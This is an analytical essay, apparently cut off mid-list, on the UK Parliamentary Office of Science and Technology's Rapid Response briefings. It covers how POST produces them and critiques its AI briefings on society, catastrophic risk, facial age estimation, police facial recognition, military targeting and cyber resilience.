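# Rapid Response briefings on AI from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

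## What POST is and how the Rapid Response series began, 1989 to 2023

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a research service inside the UK Parliament. It provides research evidence to members of the Commons and the Lords, who debate laws and question ministers, often without scientific training. Since 2020 POST has published short web briefings called Rapid Responses. The first ones explained the science of COVID-19. Later ones cover subjects such as smart meters and deep-sea mining, and since May 2024 some have covered artificial intelligence (AI). The AI briefings follow the same house rules on balance, opinion and updating as the others, and those rules explain much about how they are written.

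Members of Parliament had complained since the 1960s that they lacked specialist help. Their concerns included private companies' use of lie detectors, chemical pollution that was killing shellfish, and the AIDS crisis (Mutebi, 2025, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)*). A group of parliamentarians set up POST in 1989. It ran as a charity until 1993, and since then it has been funded to complement the work of the parliamentary libraries, bring in expert advice and support select committees (cross-party groups of members who examine a department or subject and report with recommendations).

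*The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, by POST's head, Oliver Bennett (2026), is the fullest account of the office today. Bennett counts 13 permanent staff, eight of them working on research and three on links with universities. Mutebi, who leads POST's social science work, counted 16 people in September 2025, perhaps because that figure includes temporary staff. POST belongs to the same Commons department as the House of Commons Library, which handles faster and more routine work. The Library writes briefings for debates, helps with bills, and answers thousands of confidential questions from members each year. POST covers subjects where the evidence is new or hard to interpret, and can produce about 30 major briefings a year.

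A board advises POST on which subjects to take up. According to POST's *About our board*, it meets quarterly and includes MPs and peers roughly in proportion to party strength, experts nominated by the national academies, and senior officials. One of its five MPs is Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Before a proposal reaches the board, POST staff check with Parliament's other research teams that none of them is already doing the work. They then rank proposals by how useful they would be to members, how timely they are, what POST's method would add, and whether the libraries already cover the subject. POST describes the board's task as discussing proposals for POSTnotes, its main type of briefing, and it is not clear from that description whether Rapid Responses are selected the same way.

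### How POST makes a POSTnote

According to Bennett, work on a POSTnote begins with a public announcement and a call for contributors. The call usually stays open for six to eight weeks, and POST sends it to every higher education institution in the UK. Respondents fill in an online form about their expertise and the subject, with strict word limits because some projects attract many replies. Most projects then go to a POST fellow, a PhD student whose outside funder pays for 13 weeks in Parliament. A permanent member of staff supervises the work.

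In weeks one to three the two of them settle the scope and review the literature. The review aims only to give them a basic grasp of the topic and show them whom to interview, so it covers government publications and media articles as well as academic papers. Interviews run from week two to week five, with a maximum of 15. If more people need to be heard, POST groups similar ones together in roundtables. The fellow talks to companies, public interest groups, civil servants and parliamentarians as well as academics. Bennett says this is because members need to see the evidence in its policy context, and because a briefing based only on researchers' views would have a weaker claim to impartiality.

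The first draft is due by week eight. Two colleagues from POST, the Library or a committee team read it for impartiality and accessibility. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, who include the board, any contributor named in the text, the relevant government department or regulator, and contributors from the different sides of the question. POST gives them ten working days and asks them to limit their comments to impartiality, accuracy and focus. In week 13 Bennett and a professional editor go through the reviewed draft, and POST publishes it.

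The text is limited to 3,600 words, not counting headings, tables, charts and the summary. POST's template allots 300 words to the introduction, 600 to background, 600 to the policies of the government and opposition parties, and 2,100 to the key issues. The summary must make sense on its own, without jargon or references, so that a busy member can read only that.

All of this concerns POSTnotes. Bennett says only that shorter briefings such as Rapid Responses "draw on elements of this methodology", without naming the elements. Readers therefore cannot assume that a Rapid Response involved interviews and outside review, as they can with a POSTnote, and have to look for signs of both in the briefing itself. POST's *Editorial policy*, which covers everything it publishes, is less strict than the POSTnote method, stating that authors "often" interview stakeholders and that experts "may" review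 the work before publication. Review by POST's own staff is the only step that applies to every publication, and so the only one readers can safely assume.

Rapid Responses are also easy to confuse with POST's other products, the main ones of which are defined in POST's *How to search*. POSTnotes, which go back to 1989, are four-page briefings on emerging areas of research. POSTbriefs, which began in 2000, are evidence syntheses on current affairs and committee inquiries. *How to search* defines Rapid Responses as "timely articles to inform parliamentarians of research developments". According to w4mp, a website for people who work for MPs, they appear within weeks of an important development. Rapid Evidence Assessments have the most similar name but are a separate product, which POST tried out in 2023. University researchers wrote them with POST's help, and POST's *Rapid Evidence Assessments*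 explains that they are based on a quick but comprehensive search of academic databases. POST doesn't promise such a search in its descriptions of Rapid Responses. POST also keeps an online glossary of AI terms, which contains much of its technical explanation, but it calls the glossary a resource and doesn't include it in the briefing series.

### What an author may and may not write

POST's authors use a broad range of sources, describe a range of views, avoid emotive language, and give no opinions, conclusions or recommendations of their own. A POSTnote may end with a table of policy considerations, but POST leaves members to weigh them. POST says that the views in its briefings are not its own and may not reflect those of contributors or reviewers. POST's authors and its head decide what to include.

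The rules do let an author judge the strength of evidence, and POST's training material encourages it. Mutebi offers model sentences for saying that most studies show one thing but some indicate another, or that there is insufficient evidence that a product works. Mutebi also reports that an internal project on how POST communicates uncertainty found that it needed to explain margins of error more precisely, describe the quality of studies, and say more clearly when research had not yet been peer reviewed. An author who writes that the evidence for a claim is thin still can't add that Parliament should therefore do something, or that one side of a dispute has the better case.

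House style also influences how briefings are organised. In *Parliament for Researchers* (2020), a UK Parliament training session for academics, the POST adviser Cristiana Vagnoni recommended covering the past, then the present, then the future, and said that POST almost always ends on "challenges and opportunities for the future". This ending gives members a convenient list of open questions. It also tends to present benefits and risks as comparable, whether or not the evidence for them is equally good, so readers have to watch for differences in the evidence.

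POST corrects factual errors in its publications but does not normally update them when new information appears, though it may do so when resources permit. A Rapid Response can therefore go out of date. This may do little harm on a subject like retirement leasehold, but a description of what AI systems can do may be wrong within months, so the publication date is one of the more important details in a briefing on AI.

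POST has rules for its own use of AI. In a statement shared with the Commons Library, it says that people research, draft and review all of its work. Staff sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility, but human authors and editors decide what to include, and POST takes full responsibility for what it publishes. According to Bennett, software transcribes and summarises interviews, and POST has tried using AI to review interview notes and summarise its larger briefings. In 2024 it worked with an Open University academic on a tool that helped process submissions from hundreds of experts about future issues for Parliament. Bennett credits the tool with making a consultation of that size affordable. These uses don't contradict the statement, but the experiments with summaries come close to the most sensitive part of a briefing, because POST designs the summary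 for members who will read nothing else.

### From COVID-19 to psychedelic drugs

The series began during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 20 March 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises ministers in a crisis, released 32 documents containing the evidence behind the government's response. POST summarised them in a series of short articles, one of which covered the predicted effects, based on modelling, of measures such as closing schools and stopping mass gatherings. In the same month POST opened a database for experts willing to help Parliament. More than 1,100 of them answered a survey in April, according to Bournemouth University's *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology publishes all 15 reports*. POST published the survey results separately as horizon scanning, its name for work on future issues.

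By the summer POST had published Rapid Responses on treatments, vaccines, children, face coverings and contact tracing apps, and it kept revising some of them. The article on treatments first appeared on 17 April, and w4mp's *POST* notes updates on 1 May and 6 July, by which time the number of clinical trials had risen from 524 to 2,378. The article reported early promise for the drugs dexamethasone and remdesivir, and good evidence that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients. On face coverings, POST found only "some weak evidence" of a benefit, in particular circumstances such as crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. These are firm judgements about evidence, which the rules allow. The repeated updates, however, differ greatly from the present rule.

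The Rapid Response was still a new format when Vagnoni spoke to academics that December. It was published only as a web page, whereas a POSTnote was a four-page document, and it opened with a few bullet points to help members decide whether to read on. A colleague described the series as "extremely quickly turned around summaries of research evidence". Vagnoni used a November briefing on vaccines as her example and apologised that it was already out of date.

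COVID-19 kept the series going through 2021, with briefings on virus variants, vaccine safety and long COVID. POST's *Rapid response* listing shows briefings on the future of COVID-19 vaccines and on drug therapies in March and April 2022, then nothing until one on science diplomacy in November. Only three followed in 2023. The first, at the end of February, updated an earlier account of immunity to COVID-19. The second, in May, explained human challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to learn about a disease. The third, in August, examined how effective psychedelic drugs might be against depression, and the regulatory and legal obstacles to using them. That briefing was not prompted by an emergency; it explained a developing field of research to non-specialists and set out the policy questions. POST published similar briefings on anxiety, post-traumatic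 stress disorder, eating disorders and addiction in the first half of 2024. The first general briefing on AI appeared in the middle of that run.

### How many there are

On 4 November 2026, POST's *Rapid response* listing ran to eight pages, with 15 briefings on a full page. It gives firm counts from 2023 on. Figures for earlier years are estimates based on the subjects of the pages and the dates of their images, because the best source for those years is the sitemap, a list of web addresses that does not show the type of publication.

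| Year | Rapid Responses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 45 |
| 2021 | about 20 |
| 2022 | about 5 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 |
| 2026, to 4 November | 26 |

The two sources are consistent, since eight pages mean a total of between 106 and 120, and the table adds up to about 112. Well over half of the Rapid Responses date from the first two years of the pandemic. POST nearly stopped publishing them after that, but in 2026 it published more than in the previous three years combined. Bennett writes that POST wants to meet more demand, faster, without more staff, partly through short articles that outside experts help to write. This may partly explain the rise.

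Each recent briefing has a reference number with the prefix RR, but the numbers do not follow the order of publication across the whole archive. The general briefing on AI from May 2024 is RR15, although more than 70 Rapid Responses were published before it. The publication date is therefore a better guide to when a briefing appeared in the series.

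## The general briefing on AI and society, 2024

On 2 May 2024 POST published "How is artificial intelligence affecting society?" (RR15), its first general Rapid Response on AI. In fewer than 1,000 words, POST describes the arrival of ChatGPT and deepfake videos in public life and names a few recent policy events. It then asks, "what are the known effects of AI so far?" and answers with effects on decisions, work, policing and creative work.

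Most of the material in RR15 probably came from longer briefings that POST had just finished. *Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), also known as POSTbrief 57, explained the technology to members in December, and POSTnote 708, on policy, followed in January. At the foot of RR15, POST says its research is based on literature reviews, interviews and outside review, but the people it thanks are those who helped with its "recent POSTnotes and POSTbriefs on AI". Nothing there suggests that anyone was interviewed for the Rapid Response itself.

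### A benefit and a harm for each topic

The best evidence in RR15 concerns biased decisions. Amazon reportedly scrapped an experimental system for ranking CVs because it favoured men. The company had trained it on a decade of data about successful hiring, and that data was biased towards men. A 2019 study found that a system widely used in US healthcare wrongly gave White patients priority over Black patients. It prioritised patients by past spending on their care instead of clinical need, and that spending is systematically lower for Black people.

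POST attributes bias to flawed data or developers' prejudices, but the healthcare case fits neither description well. Even if the spending records were accurate, the ranking would still have been unfair because spending was the wrong thing to measure. A rule requiring checks for data errors would not have caught this problem.

POST also writes that AI is already helping to diagnose diseases, find drugs and tailor treatments, and that this could improve patients' health. It gives no study or figure to support this, although Gajjar's references include a 2023 collection of promising healthcare uses from the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Members therefore read about two specific failures, both American, but only general claims about benefits.

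The part on work has the opposite imbalance. POST says that AI can make hiring, management and pay-setting more efficient, particularly in gig work such as taxi driving and food delivery, and can free people for other tasks. It then cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Gajjar reports the same estimate more precisely. It is for generative AI, and McKinsey expected three quarters of the value to come from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development, which have little to do with delivery riders' pay.

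The harms that POST lists alongside this figure do concern such workers. People whose employers monitor them with AI have reported high anxiety, and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, worries about accountability and about how automated pay decisions affect collective bargaining. So a member who compares the figure with these harms is weighing a forecast about one technology against workers' experience of another.

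On policing, POST writes that facial recognition can pick out individuals in images of very large crowds, which may help police find criminals faster. It weighs this against the rights to privacy and free expression, and notes the backlash from civil liberties groups when the government planned to let police search the passport photo database. POST gives no figures for either side. It also doesn't mention mistaken identity, though it has just described two biased systems. People can object to mass monitoring however accurate the cameras are, but judging the risk of wrongful stops requires measured error rates. Without them, the dispute looks like one about values alone. POST returned to the subject in 2026.

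POST gives copyright the most space and cites the most official sources on it. It covers the benefit in one sentence, noting that AI can now produce realistic "(and entertaining)" creative works. It then asks whether AI can be an author, and whether people whose work went into the training data should have rights over the output. It reports that courts in the UK and US were considering such cases, and that the deal ending the American screenwriters' 148-day strike in 2023 gave writers more protection. In Britain, a working group of rights holders, AI developers and the Intellectual Property Office had failed to agree on a voluntary code.

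POST also cites two select committees. It dates the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) to January, although the report came out on 2 February. The peers wanted the government to set out options for protecting rights holders, including new legislation if necessary. The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee also called for action in April, concerned that the status quo favoured AI developers. Quoting committees lets POST present a call for legislation to members without making one itself. But POST leaves out the developers' own argument for training on published work, so this part is the most one-sided of the four despite its sources.

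RR15 ends without a recommendation. POST writes that AI has "immense potential to aid society" but could also cause harms, including greater inequality, and that the outcome will depend on regulation, safety measures, access, ownership, use and public attitudes. This list closely resembles one in POSTbrief 57, which ends a passage on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, theoretical systems that would match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Gajjar applies the list there to the "risks and opportunities posed by future forms of AI", while RR15 applies it to AI in general, without that context.

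### The risks POST left out

RR15 mentions the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 only in a list of policy events. POST calls it an international AI summit and doesn't mention that it was about safety. The briefing also doesn't discuss loss of control (a highly capable system pursuing aims that people did not intend), misuse on a catastrophic scale, or human extinction.

POST's longer briefings said a little more about existential risk. Gajjar explains that 28 countries agreed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley, and includes "potential existential risks" in a list of nine possible harms. A footnote defines these, in the words of a Cambridge research centre, as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Gajjar uses the phrase again in a passage on "black box" models, whose workings may be impossible to trace, and reports a concern that freely available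 frontier models could help attackers target national infrastructure. But the briefing does not explain how AI might cause human extinction or how likely experts think this is. The overview at the front, which is all that many members will read, does not list existential risk among its concerns.

The summary of UK Parliament's *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* (POSTnote 708, 2024) gives privacy, intellectual property and disinformation as examples of risk. In the key points, POST adds security, transparency, liability and labour rights, and reports that some people want mandatory impact assessments or bans on certain uses. The key points do not mention extreme risks. This may be partly because none of the 19 contributors POST names is from an organisation devoted to catastrophic or existential risk. They come from bodies including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Liberty, the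 Trades Union Congress and Google.

The Lords committee went much further. It took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and sorted the dangers by scale. The most immediate came from making existing crimes easier and cheaper, among them cyber attacks, terrorism, disinformation and the production of child sexual abuse images. The next level was catastrophe, with indicative thresholds of more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described three ways this might come about:

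- A model could make it easier for malicious people to create and release a biological or chemical agent.
- Future models could become part of hacking tools that work semi-autonomously and improve themselves.
- A model connected to water, power or security systems could suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to find the fault.

The committee judged such catastrophes unlikely within three years but could not rule them out. It was more troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed this and said that the warning signs of a pandemic, by contrast, are well understood.

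Existential risk came last. In the committee's baseline scenario, governments and companies gradually build extremely capable AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage, and people then lose control of it. Witnesses disagreed about how seriously to take this. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". The models still could not make and carry out long-term plans, and Russell could not say with any certainty that solving this would take more than 20 years. The committee concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and very probably not within ten. It called wider concern exaggerated and asked ministers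 not to let it distract them from opportunities and more immediate risks.

There is a good case for RR15's narrower scope. POST had asked about known effects so far, which do not include extinction. Members deal with constituents who have lost pay or been stopped by police, and existing law is relevant to those cases. The Lords committee itself complained that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". A dispute about probabilities is also hard to summarise fairly under rules that bar the author from giving an opinion, and RR15 directed readers to POST's longer reports.

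POST did not apply the test of known effects evenly. McKinsey's figure in the trillions is a forecast, and so is the hope of better health from AI medicine. It seems inconsistent to include speculative benefits but exclude speculative harms. Some of the missing harms were also already known. The Lords committee had reported three months earlier that people were using image generators to make realistic child sexual abuse material, but RR15 does not cover that, or fraud and cyber attacks.

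Even in a short briefing, POST could have included a few sentences on catastrophic risk and attributed them to the committee without breaking its own rules. In a web summary of the Lords report, UK Parliament (2024) told general readers that "a robot apocalypse is not likely", and then covered catastrophic risk in a few sentences, including the absence of warning signs. In a speech that November, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, the Liberal Democrat peer Strasburger (2024) called the committee's three-year assurance on existential risk, which runs to February 2027, "not very reassuring".

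RR15 does not mention the risk of extinction, though a briefing of its length could reasonably have given it two sentences. A member who had heard about the Bletchley summit and wanted to know why it had attracted so much attention would not have found out from RR15. The briefing also omits misuse that was already happening, which is even harder to defend.

### Where POST explains generative AI

RR15 does not explain how ChatGPT works, and it contains the words "large language models" only in the title of the Lords report. POST gives that explanation in POSTbrief 57 and in its online AI glossary of 23 January 2024, neither of which is a Rapid Response.

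Gajjar starts with machine learning, in which a system uses patterns in sample data to build a model that can make predictions about new data. A foundation model has learned from so much data that developers can adapt it to many different tasks. A large language model is a foundation model that learns from text. Developers trained the model behind the first public ChatGPT on 300 billion words from the internet. Many large language models use a design called a transformer, which identifies how words and phrases relate and predicts the next word. Developers can then fine-tune the model, for instance by having people rate its answers, with positive values for good ones and negative values for bad ones. OpenAI did this to reduce inaccurate, violent and biased output from ChatGPT.

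According to Gajjar, these models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", because they choose words that are likely to go together and cannot tell whether the result is accurate. Biased training data and a lack of recent information add to the problem, as does people's tendency to favour automated advice.

Generative AI is the wider term, covering images, audio and video as well as text. One older way of producing images, the generative adversarial network, uses two networks. The first generates artificial examples, and the second compares them with real ones and identifies the differences. The first uses this feedback to adjust its output until the second can no longer distinguish the artificial examples from the real ones.

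Most of this is clear and would serve a newcomer well. The weak point is POST's glossary entry on parameters, which says that models learn them "from factors such as the model size and training datasets". People usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, so this is close to circular. The Lords committee gave a better definition of parameters, or weights, as values that change during training to teach the model how to arrive at answers.

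POST does not routinely update the glossary either, and some of its AI material is out of date. Under "frontier AI", POST quotes a government definition, highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and adds that this "currently" means a few large language models including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The entry still read that way in June 2026, although Google had renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, about two weeks after the glossary appeared. The definition still works because it refers to whichever models are most advanced at the time, and the entries on training methods also hold up, but the examples are dated and the word "currently" makes this harder to notice. POSTbrief 57 has the same problem. Gajjar's list of the limits of language models, such as trouble with context and with constructing accurate phrases, is a poor guide to the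 models of 2026, though the briefing has its date printed on every page.

No Rapid Response seems to be mainly about large language models. RR15 comes closest among the early ones, and only part of a later POST briefing on cyber resilience is about AI.

### "Cyber security of elections"

On 23 May 2024, three weeks after RR15, POST published a Rapid Response on the cyber security of elections. According to a summary in POST's *Digital technologies*, it discusses the risks, their possible effects on election outcomes, and ways of tackling them. The summary does not mention AI or deepfakes, but POSTbrief 57 covers both. Gajjar reports concern that malicious actors will find it easier to produce disinformation at scale, including about elections. Gajjar also explains that watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, are only a partial answer because text watermarks can be easy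 to remove and people can add fake ones to genuine material.

POST published the briefing the day after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. ODIHR (2024), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported that most of the people it interviewed had not expected an election before the autumn. Since a Rapid Response usually takes weeks to produce, POST had probably begun this one with a later election in mind.

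The briefing came almost too late to be used in Parliament. On the day it appeared, Margaret Beckett, chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, wrote to Sunak about threats to the election and asked for action in Parliament's final two days, according to The Record's *UK national security committee warns country ‘must be prepared’ for election interference* (2024). Parliament dissolved on 30 May, so there were no MPs to brief until after the vote.

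AI had less measured effect on that year's elections than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, later told a committee that its research had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected election results in 2024. There was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. The institute's finding does not rule out damage to public trust or to the people whose faces and voices the deepfakes copied.

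## Briefings on cyber security and facial analysis, written with academics, 2026

Between April and July 2026 POST published four Rapid Responses on particular uses of AI. They cover facial recognition in policing (RR94, 8 April), a planned military targeting network (RR97, 20 May), cyber resilience (RR99, 8 June) and facial age estimation (RR106, 16 July). RR106 is the only one written by an outside academic. People working in Parliament wrote the other three, and academics advised on two of them.

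### An author from outside Parliament

POST is working with the House of Commons Library to develop its short articles by outside experts, which are meant to save staff time. According to Bennett, the project will test whether a standard approach can keep the articles up to POST's usual quality. POST had worked with academic co-authors before, for example on psychedelic therapy for addiction.

RR106 fits this model, although its acknowledgements do not mention the project. In March 2026 UK Parliament's Knowledge Exchange Unit advertised for an expert to work with POST staff on a briefing of up to 1,500 words (*New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament*, 2026). The deadline was 20 March. In May POST directly approached Subhajit Basu, a professor of law and technology, according to the University of Leeds' *School of Law academic advises Parliament on facial age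 estimation (FAE) technology*. It is unclear whether the advertisement had failed to produce an author. The Research and Innovation Policy Support Fund paid for Basu's time.

The work took between 7 and 11 weeks from the approach to publication, compared with 13 for a POSTnote. Counting from the advertisement, it took at least 18 weeks. POST's own staff may have spent few hours on it, and saving their time is much of the project's purpose. But members who need the briefing also have to wait while POST finds someone to write it.

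### What the error figures mean

Facial age estimation uses AI to estimate a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. According to POST, software converts the face in a camera image or uploaded picture into a set of numbers, and a model trained on faces of known ages uses those numbers to estimate an age or age range. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans already use the technology. Demand has grown because the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms that host pornography or other harmful content to keep children away from it. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover.

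The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real ages in either direction. POST reports that the error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. For the best systems, it is around 2.5 years near the boundary between 16 and 18, with higher errors for female faces. The company Yoti reports an error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17 in its own tests.

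POST also writes that accuracy is lowest between 16 and 18 but doesn't explain why the error there is smaller than the overall error. The figures come from the Home Office guide *Facial Age Estimation*, which *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) dates to 29 May. The Home Office calls 2.5 years an "error margin" and doesn't state that it is a mean absolute error, so POST may be comparing two different measures. The overall figure may also include older adults, whose ages are harder to guess to within a few years.

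Members can't work out from an average, even a correct one, how many people are wrongly estimated to be over or under 18. Here is an invented example with five people.

| True age | Estimated age | Error in years | Result if 18 is the dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.5 | 2.5 | child taken for an adult |
| 17 | 15 | 2 | correct |
| 17 | 20.5 | 3.5 | child taken for an adult |
| 18 | 16 | 2 | adult taken for a child |
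| 19 | 21.5 | 2.5 | correct |

The errors add up to 12.5 years, so the mean absolute error is 2.5 years, and three of the five people are misclassified. If the estimates had been 13.5, 14.5, 14.5, 20.5 and 21.5, each would be wrong by 2.5 years, so the average would be the same, but nobody would be misclassified. To judge a system that sorts children from adults, members need to know the share of children it classifies as adults and the share of adults it classifies as children. The Home Office defines both rates in its guide but gives no values for them, and POST gives neither rate.

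Relevant figures existed before RR106 came out. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* covers tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on an algorithm from Cognitec, whose software the Home Office has chosen. In all four sets of photographs, Cognitec's algorithms classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18. The article also cites Home Office figures that put the mean absolute error for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa at 4.6 years. These came from *Asylum by Algorithm*, a June investigation by Lighthouse Reports that called the technology "deeply unreliable". Cognitec replied that every algorithm in the NIST tests shows such differences, and that its own bias is low for its level of overall accuracy.

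POST mentions that performance varies with ethnicity, skin tone, sex and place of birth, but not by how much. For asylum decisions this is the most serious omission in the briefing, because the overall average is a poor guide to performance on the people officers would be assessing. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the ranking of algorithms also changes with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold.

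### A challenge age of 25

Websites allow for error by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one. A site that must keep out under-18s may ask anyone who seems younger than 25 for other proof of age. All five people in the invented example would then have to show a document. The three children could not prove they were 18, and the two adults would lose a minute or two. This works well for the site because it rarely lets in a child, and wrongly challenging an adult does little harm.

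Either mistake can do harm in an asylum case, and asking for proof of age doesn't settle the matter because people often arrive without documents. If officers treated all five as children, an 18-year-old and a 19-year-old could live among children. If they lowered the age threshold to avoid this, they would treat more children as adults, and those children would lose protection. POST describes both harms clearly, but in a different part of the briefing from the challenge age, and it never asks whether a margin that suits a website would also suit asylum decisions.

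The Home Office thinks something like it could. Officers already give people the benefit of the doubt: they treat someone whose age is disputed as an adult, without further consideration, only if two of them independently judge that appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest the person is "significantly over 18". Everyone else in doubt goes to a local authority as a child, often for a fuller assessment. A similar margin in the software could protect most children from being wrongly treated as adults at the first decision, and the later assessment could identify some of the adults. But the Home Office has not said how large the margin would be, and if it were wide, the software would help little with the difficult cases, which are people near 18.

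The software also has to be compared with officers' current judgements. POST reports that 17% of the people officers first judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children. Biometric Update gives the same percentage for the opposite mistake, adults wrongly identified as children. POST was citing official statistics, so its version is more likely to be right. Either way, human judgement is a low standard, and software could in principle improve on it. The Home Office is testing the technology during 2026 and may use it at the border in 2027. In an answer of 4 June, included in Parallel Parliament's *Home Office Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister made that use subject to validation.

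### The author's opinion and POST's text

Supporters often present age estimation as less intrusive than facial recognition. Basu told the University of Leeds that this distinction "should not distract us from the consequences of getting it wrong", and wants Parliament to ask what accuracy, independent scrutiny and legal accountability it should require before anyone relies on the technology in such decisions.

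In RR106, POST attributes these criticisms to others and words them mildly. It quotes Human Rights Watch's complaint that nobody has independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings, but omits the organisation's judgement in *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) that the experiment is "cruel and unconscionable". This is reasonable under POST's rule against emotive language, though it makes the opposition sound more technical than it is.

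Basu's influence is easier to see in the four questions at the end. POST asks what level of verified accuracy is sufficient, whether high-risk uses such as immigration need stricter standards, whether independent audits should be mandatory and published, and what oversight the technology will need as it develops. These are close to Basu's concerns, and the university attributes the questions to Basu. They are good questions, but all four assume that some use will go ahead under conditions. Someone who shares Human Rights Watch's view would first ask whether to use the technology on asylum seekers at all, and a Home Office official might ask whether it does better than officers alone. An author can follow every rule about neutral wording and still influence a debate by choosing what to ask. Staff authors do this too, but their views are less often on record.

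A bigger worry is that RR106 names only Basu and a parliamentary lead, Simon Brawley, so readers can't tell whether there were any interviewees or reviewers. In its AI statement, POST describes all its publications as "authored and peer reviewed by our expert (human) staff", which is wrong about who wrote RR106. The sentence is about AI and probably predates the new approach, but POST should now change it.

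The version online on 17 July, the day after publication, had mistakes that a specialist reviewer would probably have caught. POST described the third step as matching a face against patterns from known faces, which sounds like a database search. It also listed facial recognition as a kind of age assurance and used "facial age recognition" in several headings. The original advertisement had confused the terms similarly, calling the subject "facial recognition for age verification". The distinction matters in law because data that identifies a person gets stronger protection than data that only suggests an age.

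POST later corrected all of these, but the corrected text has no note of the changes. Under its *Feedback policy*, POST tells people who report an error whether it led to a correction, but it doesn't tell Members who read the first version. The joint project with the Library raises a similar problem, because the Library frequently updates its briefings and POST normally doesn't.

### Facial recognition in policing

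RR94, by the POST fellow Joe Murphy, gives several error rates for facial recognition, whereas RR15 gave none. Police software converts a face into numbers, as age-estimation software does, but then compares them with those of known people and calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1. Some live systems, which scan passers-by, ignore scores below 0.6. POST reports that at this setting, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests.

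POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, without saying what it is a percentage of. Ten false alerts at that rate imply more than three million scanned faces. A passer-by therefore has a tiny chance of triggering a false alert, but when an officer stops someone because of an alert, the chance that the system is wrong is about one in 200. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for debating wrongful stops. POST gives no figure for how often the cameras miss a wanted person.

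On bias, POST cites a 2023 analysis that found no difference between population groups, and 2025 tests that found more false matches for Black and Asian faces. The 2025 tests were on different software, used to search stored images after a crime. Police made more than 250,000 searches of this kind in 2024. A reader could easily assume that the 2023 result applies to this software too. POST also reports that the software played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

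Its account of the law contains a more serious mistake, which POST repeats in RR106. POST writes that a court ruled in 2020 against covert use of facial recognition, but the case concerned South Wales Police, who had used their cameras openly. The Court of Appeal objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. A member relying on POST's version might conclude that a warning sign makes the cameras lawful. New legislation may settle some of this, but in July the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told peers that the legal framework was still being refined, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

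### The digital targeting web

In RR97, Murphy and Ashlee Godwin, who heads Parliament's international affairs and national security hub, describe a £1 billion Ministry of Defence initiative to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". For example, a ship's radar might detect drones, and a headquarters would confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. AI would help process the information and speed up decisions. POST expects a first version in 2026 and a fuller one in 2027, but warns that other defence IT projects and the plan that funds the work are running late.

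The phrase "enhancing armed forces' precision and lethality" in the title describes the ministry's aim, not yet a result. POST reports concerns that military AI could speed up crises and make conflict more likely, and it sets out the government's policy of "meaningful human control". In its second example, the system matches an enemy tank to the best nearby weapon. Members would most want to know what human control means at this point, but POST doesn't mention who would decide to fire.

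*Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from RUSI, a defence think tank whose staff POST thanks, is blunter. It describes the web as neither a project nor a programme, with no end state or discrete outcomes. POST could have told members that this makes spending on the web hard to scrutinise.

### "Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience"

Cyber resilience means keeping services running and data safe despite attacks and failures. To show why it matters, RR99 cites a June 2024 attack on an NHS supplier that caused 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures to be postponed. POST says AI might help by spotting unusual activity on a network, flagging fraud and phishing emails, finding weaknesses in software, summarising incidents for security staff, and checking suppliers for risks. It words these claims cautiously and gives no measured results for them.

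It devotes more space to "edge AI", models that run on a phone, laptop or other local device instead of a distant server. A power station with its own model could keep working when its connection fails, and private data could stay on site. POST mentions one drawback, that local hardware can't handle work as complex, but not that operators would have more devices to protect and update, which seems important in a briefing about resilience. Two of the nine people POST thanks work at the National Edge AI Hub, which may partly explain the emphasis.

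RR99 also contains several factual errors:

- POST writes that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill entered the Commons in 2024. Ministers announced it in the King's Speech that July but introduced it on 12 November 2025.
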